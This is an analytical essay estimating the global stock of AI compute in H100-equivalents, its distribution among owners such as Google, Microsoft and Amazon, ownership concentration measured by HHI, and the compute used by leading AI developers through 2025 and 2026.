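The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The stock must have started the year at about 6.7 million H100e and gained about 13.3 million. If additions grow 2.5-fold every year after that, additions in 2026 would be 33 million and the stock would reach 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. In 2027 it would grow 2.6-fold. After a surge, additions are large relative to the existing stock, so the stock grows faster than annual additions for a few years until the two growth rates converge.

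### Chips that are sold but not running

Owners need time to install new chips and connect them to power and cooling, so total sales exceed the compute in operation. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. No similar figure exists for the whole industry.

Sales are growing so fast that even a short delay between a chip's sale and its first use changes the estimate of compute in operation. If the delay was one quarter, the compute running at the end of 2025 was what designers had sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it was two quarters, the total was about 12 million. A company running 1 million H100e would therefore have 5 percent of all compute sold, but 6 percent of compute in operation with a one-quarter delay and 8 percent with a two-quarter delay. Epoch AI uses one quarter as its reference case,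 and CoreWeave's experience makes that more plausible than two. Shortages of power or finished buildings could still delay other owners for longer.

A count based on revenue leaves out chips until a customer buys them. Nvidia's roughly 700,000 unsold H200s, for example, equaled 3.5 percent of all the H100e sold by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total, though it puts a typical chip's lifespan at three to six years. The overcount is small for now because the industry sold so little in its early years. Nvidia and Google sold about 280,000 H100e in 2022. If owners had scrapped all of those chips by the end of 2025, the world total would fall by 1.4 percent. Removing the two companies' 2023 sales as well would bring the reduction to about 8 percent. Retirement will matter more if growth slows, since old chips will then make up a larger part of the stock.

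The count also omits some designers. Epoch believes that they add up to less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute:

- Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, most of them probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power.
- Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but has said little about how many.
- Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each about equal to an H100 on paper. It probably fell short, because it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in the middle of the year.
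- Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova are smaller specialists. Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, before Nvidia took over much of the company.

The data include only a rough guess for Amazon's older chips, 200,000 to 1 million units, and leave out its new Trainium3. These gaps hardly change the world total, but they matter more for the totals of particular owners, because nearly all the missing Meta, Microsoft and Amazon chips belong to the companies that designed them.

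### What the H100e leaves out

An H100 and an H200 each count as one H100e, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. The B200 and B300 also count the same as each other, even though the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory and costs roughly 16 percent more.

Buyers care about more than a chip's H100e figure. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet customers paid about $12,000 for one in 2024. That is about $80,000 per H100e, when an ordinary H100 cost around $28,000. Buyers paid this much partly because export controls had left them few alternatives, and partly because Nvidia had cut the chip's arithmetic speed but kept its large, fast memory, which is useful for running models. Counting H20s in H100e therefore understates how much their Chinese owners can do with them.

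Memory matters most when a model works as an agent. The system stores intermediate results for everything the model has read and written so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In a long session these results can fill the chips' memory, and the system must then move them to slower storage or another machine and fetch them back before the model needs them. For this reason SemiAnalysis calls agentic inference "inherently a systems problem". *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance between arithmetic and memory also varies widely with the agent's task and the model's design. No single conversion rate between chips will therefore suit every agent.

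An H100e count can miss large differences in how much work systems do. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays real coding-agent sessions on a system and measures how many agents it can serve at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of power. In the first results, which Forkast reported, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, served 91,507 agents per megawatt. That is about 26 times the 3,551 served by a server with eight of AMD's MI355X chips, although each chip of either kind counts as about 2.5 H100e and has the same power rating.

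The comparison puts AMD at a disadvantage. Artificial Analysis set up the AMD server itself, and AMD's engineers could probably have got better performance from it. The comparison is also between a server and a whole rack, so it tests the connections between chips as well as the chips. But Nvidia's own products differ from each other almost as much. The GB300 system served roughly 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, though its chips perform only about a quarter more 8-bit operations per watt.

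Epoch's Inference Performance Index takes memory and the connections between chips into account. Li found that agent capacity measured with this index grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, which implies that newer hardware provides more agent capacity per H100e. If both figures describe the stock, owners added 360 units of agent capacity and 160 units of 8-bit compute for every 100 units of each in place at the start of the year. Each new H100e would then have brought 2.25 times as much agent capacity as an old one (360 ÷ 160).

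A difference of that size could change the order of the largest holders. If one company has 3 million H100e, of which 1 million is new, and another has 2.5 million, of which 2 million is new, the first leads by 20 percent in H100e. In agent capacity, the first has 2 + 1 × 2.25 = 4.25 million units and the second has 0.5 + 2 × 2.25 = 5 million, so the second leads by 18 percent.

Among real owners, Google's position depends most on the choice of unit, because its lead in H100e comes from its TPUs, as Epoch AI notes. Whether Google also leads in agent capacity depends on how TPUs compare with Nvidia's newest racks in memory and networking. When two owners have different kinds of chips, a lead of less than about two to one in H100e is weak evidence that the larger owner can run more agents. The H100e is a better guide to capacity for training large models, because arithmetic takes up more of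 the chips' time in training. Its data also cover a longer period and are more complete than those for any other unit.

### Counting sites instead of sales

Another way to measure AI compute is to list the places that hold it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) compiles public information on the performance, cost, power needs, owners and locations of about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary of the results, the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while the cost of acquiring one doubled every 13 months. Epoch maintains the data as GPU Clusters. The list covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total cluster performance, according to a news brief on Epoch AI's databases.

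Epoch AI later built a second register, Frontier Data Centers, which tracks large sites through satellite images and permits. These sources show when buildings go up and how much power a site can use, but estimating its compute also requires knowing which chips are inside. An H100 needs 700 watts, while a B200 needs 1,200 watts and counts as 2.5 H100e, so a given amount of power supports about 1.5 times as much compute with B200s. Epoch generally gives its site estimates an 80 percent interval from two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure.

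The register is most useful for showing where and when compute appears, which sales data cannot show. The world's largest site had a capacity of 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's xAI, came online. The biggest sites are growing faster than total sales, so a register of big sites should cover a growing share of the world's compute.

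Estimates of a chip total based on individual sites can be far off. Epoch first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2s, when it had 1.4 million. In early January 2026, You and colleagues estimated that two campuses Amazon had built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held 1.3 million chips, and guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2s. Epoch wrote in a database note that it was relatively confident the total exceeded 2 million.

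Part of the mistake was counting chips that Amazon had only planned to install. Amazon had said that the Indiana campus would have 1 million chips by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI now estimates that it had 714,000 in late December. With 320,000 in Mississippi, the two campuses held just over 1 million. The larger error was assuming that they held half of all Trainium2s, when they held about 74 percent. Counting chips at known sites gave a sound minimum but a poor estimate of the total. Scaling up a register from an assumed coverage of "10 to 20 percent" has the same problem, because the total at 10 percent is twice the total at 20 percent.

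Registers can also mix working sites with planned ones. Voronoi used Epoch's data to report that ten leading countries "collectively operate" clusters with the computing power of 79 million H100s. That is almost four times what designers had sold by the end of 2025 and nearly twice the projected total for September 2026, so the figure must include sites that are planned or under construction.

The Frontier Data Centers register reportedly covered about 27 percent of the world's compute in July 2026, but that figure is uncertain for the same reason. If it counts only working chips, the register covered between 7 and 9 million H100e, as much as seven to nine sites the size of Stargate Abilene in November. If it includes unfinished buildings, the real coverage was lower. Until this is clear, it is safer to use the register for individual sites than to derive a world total from it.

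Estimating owners' shares from a register is even riskier, because some companies announce every large site and others announce nothing. If a company owns 5 of the world's 100 units of compute, and the register lists all 5 but only 10 of everyone else's, the company appears to own a third of the total. Sales data are a better basis for estimating shares.

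## Assigning the chips to their owners

Sales estimates give the number of chips but rarely show which companies end up with them. Custom and Chinese chips are the easiest to assign. Epoch AI attributes every TPU sold through 2025 to Google, every Trainium chip to Amazon, and every Huawei chip to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips, which supplied about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign because Nvidia sells to many companies, often through server makers.

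### Dividing up Nvidia's sales

In most quarters Nvidia tells investors what share of its data center revenue came from its largest cloud customers.

| Quarter ending | Share of data center revenue | Customers included |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | roughly 45% | cloud service providers |
| January 2025 | approximately 50% | large cloud service providers |
| April 2025 | just under 50% | large cloud service providers |
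| July 2025 | approximately 50% | large cloud service providers |
| January 2026 | slightly over 50% | top five cloud providers and hyperscalers |

The last row, for January 2026, includes Meta, which has no cloud business. The other rows cover only "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. With Meta added, the July 2025 figure would have been a little over 60 percent. The five companies' share therefore fell by perhaps eight to ten points in half a year, although Nvidia gave nearly the same number both times.

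These percentages are estimates. Many chips go first to server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro, so Nvidia infers the final buyer from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

To divide the hyperscalers' half among the companies, Epoch AI uses estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and from the research firm Omdia.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia: Nvidia chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: same, 2025 |
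|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | | 125,000 | 5% | 7–8% |

Omdia counted chips rather than dollars, so Epoch AI scales the counts to make the five companies total 45 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Microsoft bought 485,000 of the five companies' 1,199,000 chips, which gives it 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, close to Bloomberg's estimate of 19 percent. Both figures are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, including gaming chips. Data center products made up 88 percent of that total in 2024, so Epoch AI divides by 0.88 to get shares of data center revenue.

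Neither source covers most of 2025, when Nvidia sold almost three times as much computing capacity as in 2024. Epoch AI slightly raised its estimates of Amazon's and Google's shares for that year because large cloud providers accounted for a larger share of Nvidia's revenue. Press reports make a collapse in either company's purchases unlikely. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell systems. Ten billion dollars was about 5 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for the year.

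The evidence for Oracle's share is weaker. Its capital spending was about half of Meta's, and nearly all of it went on computing equipment because Oracle leases its buildings. A share of 7 to 8 percent would mean it bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Stargate Abilene had about half that amount by September, a plausible proportion for Oracle's largest project.

Capital spending also provides a check on the estimates for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia chips. If Meta had stayed at 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, the share of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025. That is hard to believe when AI was driving the growth in Meta's spending, so Epoch AI raised its estimate for Meta to 13 percent. But a second calculation, which estimates how much of each company's capital spending reaches Nvidia, gave 11 percent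 for Meta and 18 percent for Microsoft. The check confirms the rough size of both companies' shares but is too imprecise to distinguish between estimates two or three points apart. It is even less useful for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on their own chips and, in Amazon's case, on warehouses.

An error in the split affects the top-five share less than the individual companies' shares, because Nvidia's statements constrain estimates of how much the five bought in total. If Microsoft's true share was 18 percent instead of 21, most of the three-point difference probably belongs to the other four.

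### Correcting for bulk discounts

A company's share of Nvidia's revenue equals its share of the chips only if every customer pays the same price. SemiAnalysis reported that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for servers than neoclouds do. Let P be the full price, h the hyperscalers' share of the market and d their discount. Hyperscalers pay P(1 − d) and everyone else pays P, so the average price is

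h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − hd)

Dividing the hyperscalers' spending by this average gives too few chips, because they actually paid less. The correction is the average price divided by the price they paid:

factor = P(1 − hd) ÷ P(1 − d) = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With h = 0.5, a discount of 5 percent gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.03, and a discount of 10 percent gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06. Epoch AI therefore raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6 percent. Nvidia reports a share of revenue, while h is a share of chips, but using one for the other changes the factor by only about 0.003.

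Nvidia may not give such a discount. On its latest earnings call, management said that customers received the same pricing, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. SemiAnalysis could also be right, because it compared server prices, and server makers may offer discounts that Nvidia doesn't. If only server makers give the discount, the chip counts need no correction, and the five hyperscalers' share of the world's compute is one or two percentage points lower than Epoch AI estimates.

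### Who owned what at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates the remaining holdings by other methods. For AMD's chips, it starts from Omdia's estimate that Meta bought about half of the MI300X chips sold in 2024, Microsoft 30 percent and Oracle just over 10 percent. It applies these shares to 2025 with wide ranges, from 30 to 60 percent for Meta. AMD chips make up a fifth of Meta's compute, so that fifth depends largely on Omdia's estimate for 2024. For xAI, Epoch AI uses the capacity of the company's two Memphis data centers. This probably gives too low a figure, because chips arrive before they start running. CoreWeave publishes enough about its data centers for a separate estimate.

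The table gives the results as shares of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reported Epoch AI's estimates.

| Owner | H100e | 90% interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | | 17% |
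| Amazon | about 2.5 million | | 12.5% |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million | 11.5% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 | 4.3% |
| xAI | about 550,000 | | 2.8% |
| Chinese customers, official purchases | about 1 million | | 5% |
| Other | about 3.4 million | | 17% |

Microsoft's compute is mostly Nvidia chips. If the estimate for Microsoft is as uncertain as the one for Meta's Nvidia chips, the interval runs from about 2.7 to 4.4 million H100e. Oracle's interval should be wider in relative terms, since few analysts have covered its purchases.

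The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. They owned about 60 percent of Nvidia's chips, but their share of the total was higher because Google and Amazon owned all the TPUs and Trainium chips.

Google accounts for much of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that the company had 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024, about 20 percent of the world's compute. Over the next year its holdings grew 3.7-fold while the world's stock tripled. TPUs made up three-quarters of its compute at the end of 2025.

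"Other" includes neoclouds (such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda), businesses that buy their own chips, national laboratories, and Tesla, which had 120,000 H100e by its own count in September 2025. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the unassigned Nvidia chips. However, CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. If so, those 15 own less than 0.9 million of the 3.4 million H100e, and neoclouds can own a majority only if there are many smaller ones or large ones in Asia.

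### The HHI of owners

The seven named companies contribute the following to the HHI:

25² + 17² + 12.5² + 11.5² + 5² + 4.3² + 2.8² ≈ 1,250

This is also the HHI of the whole market if "Other" and China consist of many tiny holders. The result is higher if each group counts as one holder:

| Treatment of the two groups | HHI |
|---|---|
| Both are many tiny holders | 1,250 |
| China is one holder, "Other" is many | 1,280 |
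| "Other" is one holder, China is many | 1,540 |
| Each is one holder | 1,565 |

The gap of about 300 points comes almost entirely from uncertainty about who owns the chips in "Other", and most of it can be ruled out. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so no company in "Other" or China should have more than about 4.3 percent. Even if "Other" consisted of four companies of nearly that size, it would add only about 70 points, and China could add about 20. The HHI of companies is therefore between 1,250 and 1,350.

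Counting China as one holder makes sense only for questions about states. Epoch AI's "China" category covers all companies based in mainland China, and it doesn't mean that the Chinese government owns their chips.

Errors in the estimate for Google could affect the HHI about as much as the unknown owners could. The lower bound on the HHI is 1,250, but it would be 1,160 at the low end of Google's interval and 1,360 at the high end.

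All these results are below 1,800, the level above which American authorities consider a market highly concentrated. Eight equal owners would produce an HHI of 1,250. The ownership HHI is this low even though the top five hold 71 percent, because that share is split among fairly large rivals and the largest has only a quarter of the total. Chip design is much more concentrated, with an HHI of about 4,600 for the computing capacity sold in the third quarter of 2025.

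### Why two-thirds became 71 percent

Epoch AI first estimated the top-five share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. The later figures for the same dates, 71 and 63 percent, differ because of a mistake in the denominator.

Epoch AI calculates "Other" by subtracting the named owners' chips from the total. Until April 15, 2026, its data did not properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips, so they were counted both as Oracle's and as part of "Other". According to Epoch AI, this inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5 percent. The five companies' 14.2 million H100e were 68 percent of the inflated total of 21 million and are 71 percent of the corrected 20 million, so the correction explains the whole change. If the early 2024 total was also about 5 percent too high, correcting it would raise the companies' share at that time from 60 percent to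 63.

Both figures are still in circulation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), dated April 6, now puts the share at over 70 percent, but Network World reported "more than 60%" on April 10. Anyone who compares an early article with the current data could mistake the correction for a rise in concentration.

In March 2026, Epoch AI corrected its Trainium2 count, which removed roughly 0.7 million H100e. With the old count, Amazon would have had about 3.2 million H100e, close to Microsoft. The error was large for Amazon but hardly changed the top five companies' combined share, which would have been 72 percent with the old count, because it added nearly the same amount to their compute and to the total.

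### Omdia's lower counts

Omdia's counts for 2024 are lower than Epoch AI's. By Omdia's count, five buyers took 1.2 million Nvidia chips, which would be only 44 percent of the roughly 2.7 million Hoppers Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold that year. Nvidia's statements suggest a share above 50 percent once Meta is included. Omdia's total for all customers is also well below Epoch AI's, perhaps because Omdia's covered only part of the year.

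If Omdia missed the same proportion of every company's chips, Epoch AI's estimates are unaffected, because they use only the ratios between companies. But Omdia may have missed a larger proportion of Meta's. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, while Omdia counted 224,000. The plan would have given Meta 12.5 percent of all Hoppers, while Omdia's counts imply only 9 or 10 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. The plan is weak evidence because Meta never confirmed that it carried it out, but it suggests that Epoch AI's 11 percent for 2024 is more likely too low than too high.

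### The CoreWeave check

CoreWeave is the best test of the method because it publishes its power capacity every quarter and has published its number of chips for some years. It ended 2023 with 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts, and 2024 with 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts. It therefore added 290 megawatts for 197,000 GPUs, or about 1,472 watts per GPU, including the rest of the server and the network. That is close to the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI calculates from the specifications of H100 servers.

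For 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which rose to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that the company bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and that each B200 or B300 needed between 2,080 and 2,258 watts. These assumptions imply about 247,000 new GPUs. By this estimate, CoreWeave was operating 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e, at the end of the year. Chips it had bought but not yet installed bring the total to 852,000 H100e. The number of uninstalled chips is unclear, because Epoch AI's write-up gives 79,000 but the totals imply only about 23,000.

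One of Epoch AI's two checks on its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet compares predicted revenue with actual revenue. If H100s and H200s rent for $2 an hour and newer chips for $3, and customers use 80 percent of the available hours, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. The match is good but mostly tests the number of older chips. More than half of the capacity added in 2025 arrived in the fourth quarter and accounts for only about $0.3 billion of the predicted revenue, so the prediction would still be close if Epoch AI had miscounted those chips badly.

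The other check uses Stargate Abilene, which had about 864 H100e per megawatt in March 2026. At that rate, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would hold 734,000 H100e, 6 percent below Epoch AI's estimate. But Abilene uses Blackwell chips, which provide more compute per watt, while about half of CoreWeave's GPUs are older Hoppers, so Abilene should have had clearly more compute per megawatt than CoreWeave. By these estimates it had less. If Abilene's ratio is right for Blackwells and applies only to the power that CoreWeave added in 2025, CoreWeave's operating fleet was about 670,000 H100e, 14 percent smaller than Epoch AI's figure. Abilene may instead have had power that it wasn't using yet, which would have lowered its ratio. Even so, an interval of only 3 percent either way is too narrow for the operating fleet.

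A 14 percent error would change CoreWeave's share of the world's compute by about half a percentage point. The check also doesn't test the hyperscalers' shares, which come from revenue and analysts' estimates rather than power capacity.

### When overlapping intervals leave the ranking open

Two owners' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which owner has more. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 11 and 15 million H100e, and that company A bought 20 to 22 percent of them and company B 15 to 17 percent. A then has between 2.2 and 3.3 million and B between 1.65 and 2.55 million. The intervals overlap, but A has more than B whatever the total. B could have 2.55 million only if Nvidia sold 15 million, and then A would have at least 3 million. Epoch AI warns about this because its intervals include uncertainty about the total number of Nvidia chips, which affects all owners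 at once.

The warning applies best to companies that own mostly Nvidia chips, such as Microsoft and Oracle. It is less useful for ranking Amazon and Meta, because much of Amazon's compute is Trainium chips, a fifth of Meta's is AMD chips, and errors in estimating the two are unrelated. The central estimates for Amazon and Meta are also only 8 percent apart. If both are about as uncertain as Meta's interval suggests, there is roughly a one in three chance that Meta owned more compute than Amazon.

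Google's first place is much more certain. Microsoft could have owned more only if the estimate of Google's TPUs is far too high and the estimate of Microsoft's Nvidia chips is far too low. Using the inferred interval for Microsoft, the chance of this is about 2 percent. This applies only to compute measured in H100e, not to agent capacity.

### Choices that change the top-five share

Some disagreements about the top-five share come from definitions rather than errors. Each row of the table changes one choice and keeps the others.

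| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Leave Oracle out and count four hyperscalers | share falls from 71% to 66% |
| Assume no bulk discount | falls by 1 to 2 points |
| Assign Abilene's chips to the owners of the site | falls by 1.3 points |
| Give Meta 30% of AMD's chips instead of 50% | falls by up to 1 point |
| Add Meta's and Microsoft's own chips | rises by up to 1 point |
| Assign TPUs sold to Anthropic to Anthropic | no change for 2025, about −2.6 points by the end of 2026 |
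| Move smuggled chips from "Other" to China | no change, but China rises from 5% to 8.5% |

Leaving out Oracle, as some sources do, has the largest effect.

How joint ventures are counted made little difference to the top-five share in 2025. Epoch AI assigns jointly owned compute to the technology company involved, so it counts Colossus 2 as xAI's even though outside investors own part of it. Since xAI isn't among the top five, dividing its chips among the investors would leave the top-five share at 71 percent. The choice will matter more when Meta's jointly owned Hyperion data center opens. If Hyperion had 1 million H100e and the world had 50 million, counting half of Hyperion's compute as the investors' would lower the top-five share by about one percentage point.

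Sales of TPUs to Anthropic will matter sooner. Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders, and Epoch AI assumes that Broadcom delivered little or nothing before 2026. Broadcom's target for 2026 was one gigawatt, which at 1,700 watts per chip is about 600,000 TPUv7s, or 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic would then own more compute than CoreWeave did at the end of 2025. The legal owner may be someone else, though, because a site that appears to be part of the deal, which the data center company Fluidstack is developing, has a complicated ownership structure.

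Smuggled chips don't affect the top-five share because Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips Nvidia sold to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI ended up in China. The smuggled chips are already in the world total as Nvidia sales, and most appear to have passed through server makers and small Asian cloud companies. Moving the central estimate of 660,000 H100e from "Other" to China brings China's share to about 8.5 percent, with a range of 6.5 to 13 percent across the full range of estimates.

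A change of two or three points in the top-five share between editions of the data is therefore not evidence of a real shift. Nvidia's rounded statements could be off by a few points, the discount is uncertain, and the TPU count alone could move the share by about one point in either direction. With the definition fixed, a margin of three or four points around 71 percent is reasonable. The rise from 63 percent is probably real, since most of these errors would affect both years in the same direction.

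### Ownership in 2026

Epoch AI's published shares stop at the end of 2025 because it had not finished its figures for early 2026 when it calculated the shares. Nvidia's results give a partial update. Nvidia said that customers outside the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. In May it introduced a "hyperscale" category, which Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) defines as public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies.

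| Quarter ending | Hyperscale | Other data center customers | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $34 billion | $28 billion | 55% |
| April 2026 | $38 billion | $37 billion | 51% |
| July 2026 | $49 billion | $40 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

The January figures are calculated backward from the April quarter's growth rates. In that quarter, hyperscale revenue grew 12 percent and revenue from other customers grew 31 percent. Nvidia said its partners had more than 80 data centers above 10 megawatts, nearly twice as many as a year earlier.

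The shift toward other customers then stopped. In the July quarter, Nvidia's revenue was $49 billion from hyperscalers and $40 billion from other customers, according to CIO Dive. Hyperscale revenue had grown by about 29 percent in three months, against 8 percent for the rest. Other customers' share was therefore 45 percent. This change could easily be missed in headlines about the same results, such as *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (Estrada, 2026). In the October quarter, hyperscale revenue again grew faster, by 23 percent against 18 percent, as AlphaSense reports. Part of the growth among other customers came from frontier developers that had begun to build their own data centers.

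The new category may not match Epoch AI's five companies. Calculated from growth rates, hyperscale revenue was about $35 billion in the quarter to October 2025 and $34 billion in the quarter to January 2026, so it fell or was flat. Yet Nvidia said at the time that revenue from hyperscalers had increased in the January quarter. Until Nvidia lists the companies in each category, it is unsafe to treat the new figures as a continuation of its earlier statements.

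With that caution, a rough estimate is that the top five owned between 69 and 71 percent of the projected 42 million H100e at the end of September 2026. This assumes they would have taken 71 percent of new capacity if their share of Nvidia's sales had held steady. The hyperscale category provided 54 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue between February and October, up to five points less than the top five's share in 2025. Because Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of new capacity, a drop of that size would lower the five's share of all additions by up to three points. Counting about 1 million H100e of TPUs as Anthropic's would lower the ownership estimate to between 67 and 69 percent.

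The owners' ranking may change faster than their combined share. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs, according to CIO Dive. If each is at least as powerful as a Blackwell, they will add at least 5 million H100e, twice Amazon's total at the end of 2025.

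## Telling owners from users

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, but it owned very little. The chips it used belonged to Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and other cloud companies. AI compute is less concentrated among users than among owners. The five largest owners held 71 percent of the world's AI compute, while the five developers with the most compute used about 38 percent.

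### Who decides what a chip computes

An owner that rents out its chips usually cannot decide what they compute until the contract ends. It can still choose who rents them next and set the price, and some contracts let it end the lease early.

A tenant with a long contract controls the chip's day-to-day work and can switch it from answering users to training a new model. SemiAnalysis describes five-year contracts as typical. Since an AI chip lasts about three to six years, such a tenant may have it for most of its working life. Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI will get 457 megawatts of capacity for six years from TensorWave, a cloud company that rents out AMD chips. Long contracts also bind the tenant. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over a decade, largely under deals it cannot cancel, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion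 AI buildout*.

A developer inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs, gets its chips from its parent company instead of renting them under a contract. The parent's executives decide how many chips it gets and can move chips to advertising or other products whenever they like.

When a cloud company runs a developer's models for its own customers, the compute is hard to assign to either company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models this way and controls the chips, so Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total, though they may equal up to a quarter of it. Epoch includes the equivalent compute for Anthropic, about 10 percent of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it. This follows each company's accounts, but OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would look larger if Epoch treated both companies the same way.

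### What five developers used at the end of 2025

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The last column assumes that owners took one quarter to install new chips, in which case about 16 million H100e were running.

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
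| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure has the best support, because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for rounding and other errors in the 2025 figure and arrives at a median of 1.95 gigawatts. It then has to estimate how much compute each megawatt supports.

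OpenAI keeps rented chips for years, so its new chips in any year should resemble what Nvidia sold at about that time. On this assumption it had about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. A Hopper needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, and a Blackwell needs 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e. The compute per megawatt is therefore

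(1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 1 × 2,090) watts ≈ 945 H100e per megawatt

Multiplying by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.84 million H100e. Epoch's estimate is a little lower, probably because OpenAI also had some older, less efficient chips.

The largest doubt is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment or also cooling and other building systems. Epoch puts a 90 percent chance on computing equipment alone. OpenAI's spending supports that reading, since the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 implies about 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when power implies 384,000 H100e and spending implies 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 based on power and 3.2-fold based on spending, while the world's stock tripled. The evidence that OpenAI had well over a million H100e is much stronger than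 the evidence that it outgrew the industry by a wide margin.

DeepMind's figure is much less certain because Google doesn't disclose how much compute the lab gets. Epoch AI estimates that 3.42 million of Google's 4.98 million H100e were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute served its cloud business in 2025. That half includes companies' use of Gemini, Google's family of models, as well as chips that Google rents to others. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models and research took 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half:

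3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

The plausible range is 20 to 61 percent for the cloud half and 40 to 81 percent for the internal half. DeepMind used 1.0 million H100e if both percentages are at the low end and 2.4 million if both are at the high end. These two guesses alone account for nearly all of the interval's width. If the errors in the OpenAI and DeepMind estimates are unrelated, the chance that OpenAI used more is only about three in five.

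Google could also have changed the ranking by reassigning chips it already had. By the same estimates, it used about 0.7 million H100e for internal work unrelated to DeepMind, such as search and advertising. Moving all of that compute to DeepMind would have given the lab 2.3 million H100e, clearly more than OpenAI had, but it would have hurt Google's main business.

Meta also has to choose how to divide its compute. About 1.72 million of its H100e were running, and Epoch AI assigns roughly half to Meta Superintelligence Labs. The rest ran recommender systems, the models that choose posts and advertisements for each user. Analysts on a podcast estimated that recommenders used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's chips in mid-2025, before Meta began spending heavily to catch up with the leading AI labs. Meta had also signed contracts to rent compute from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, but probably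 little of that capacity was running by December.

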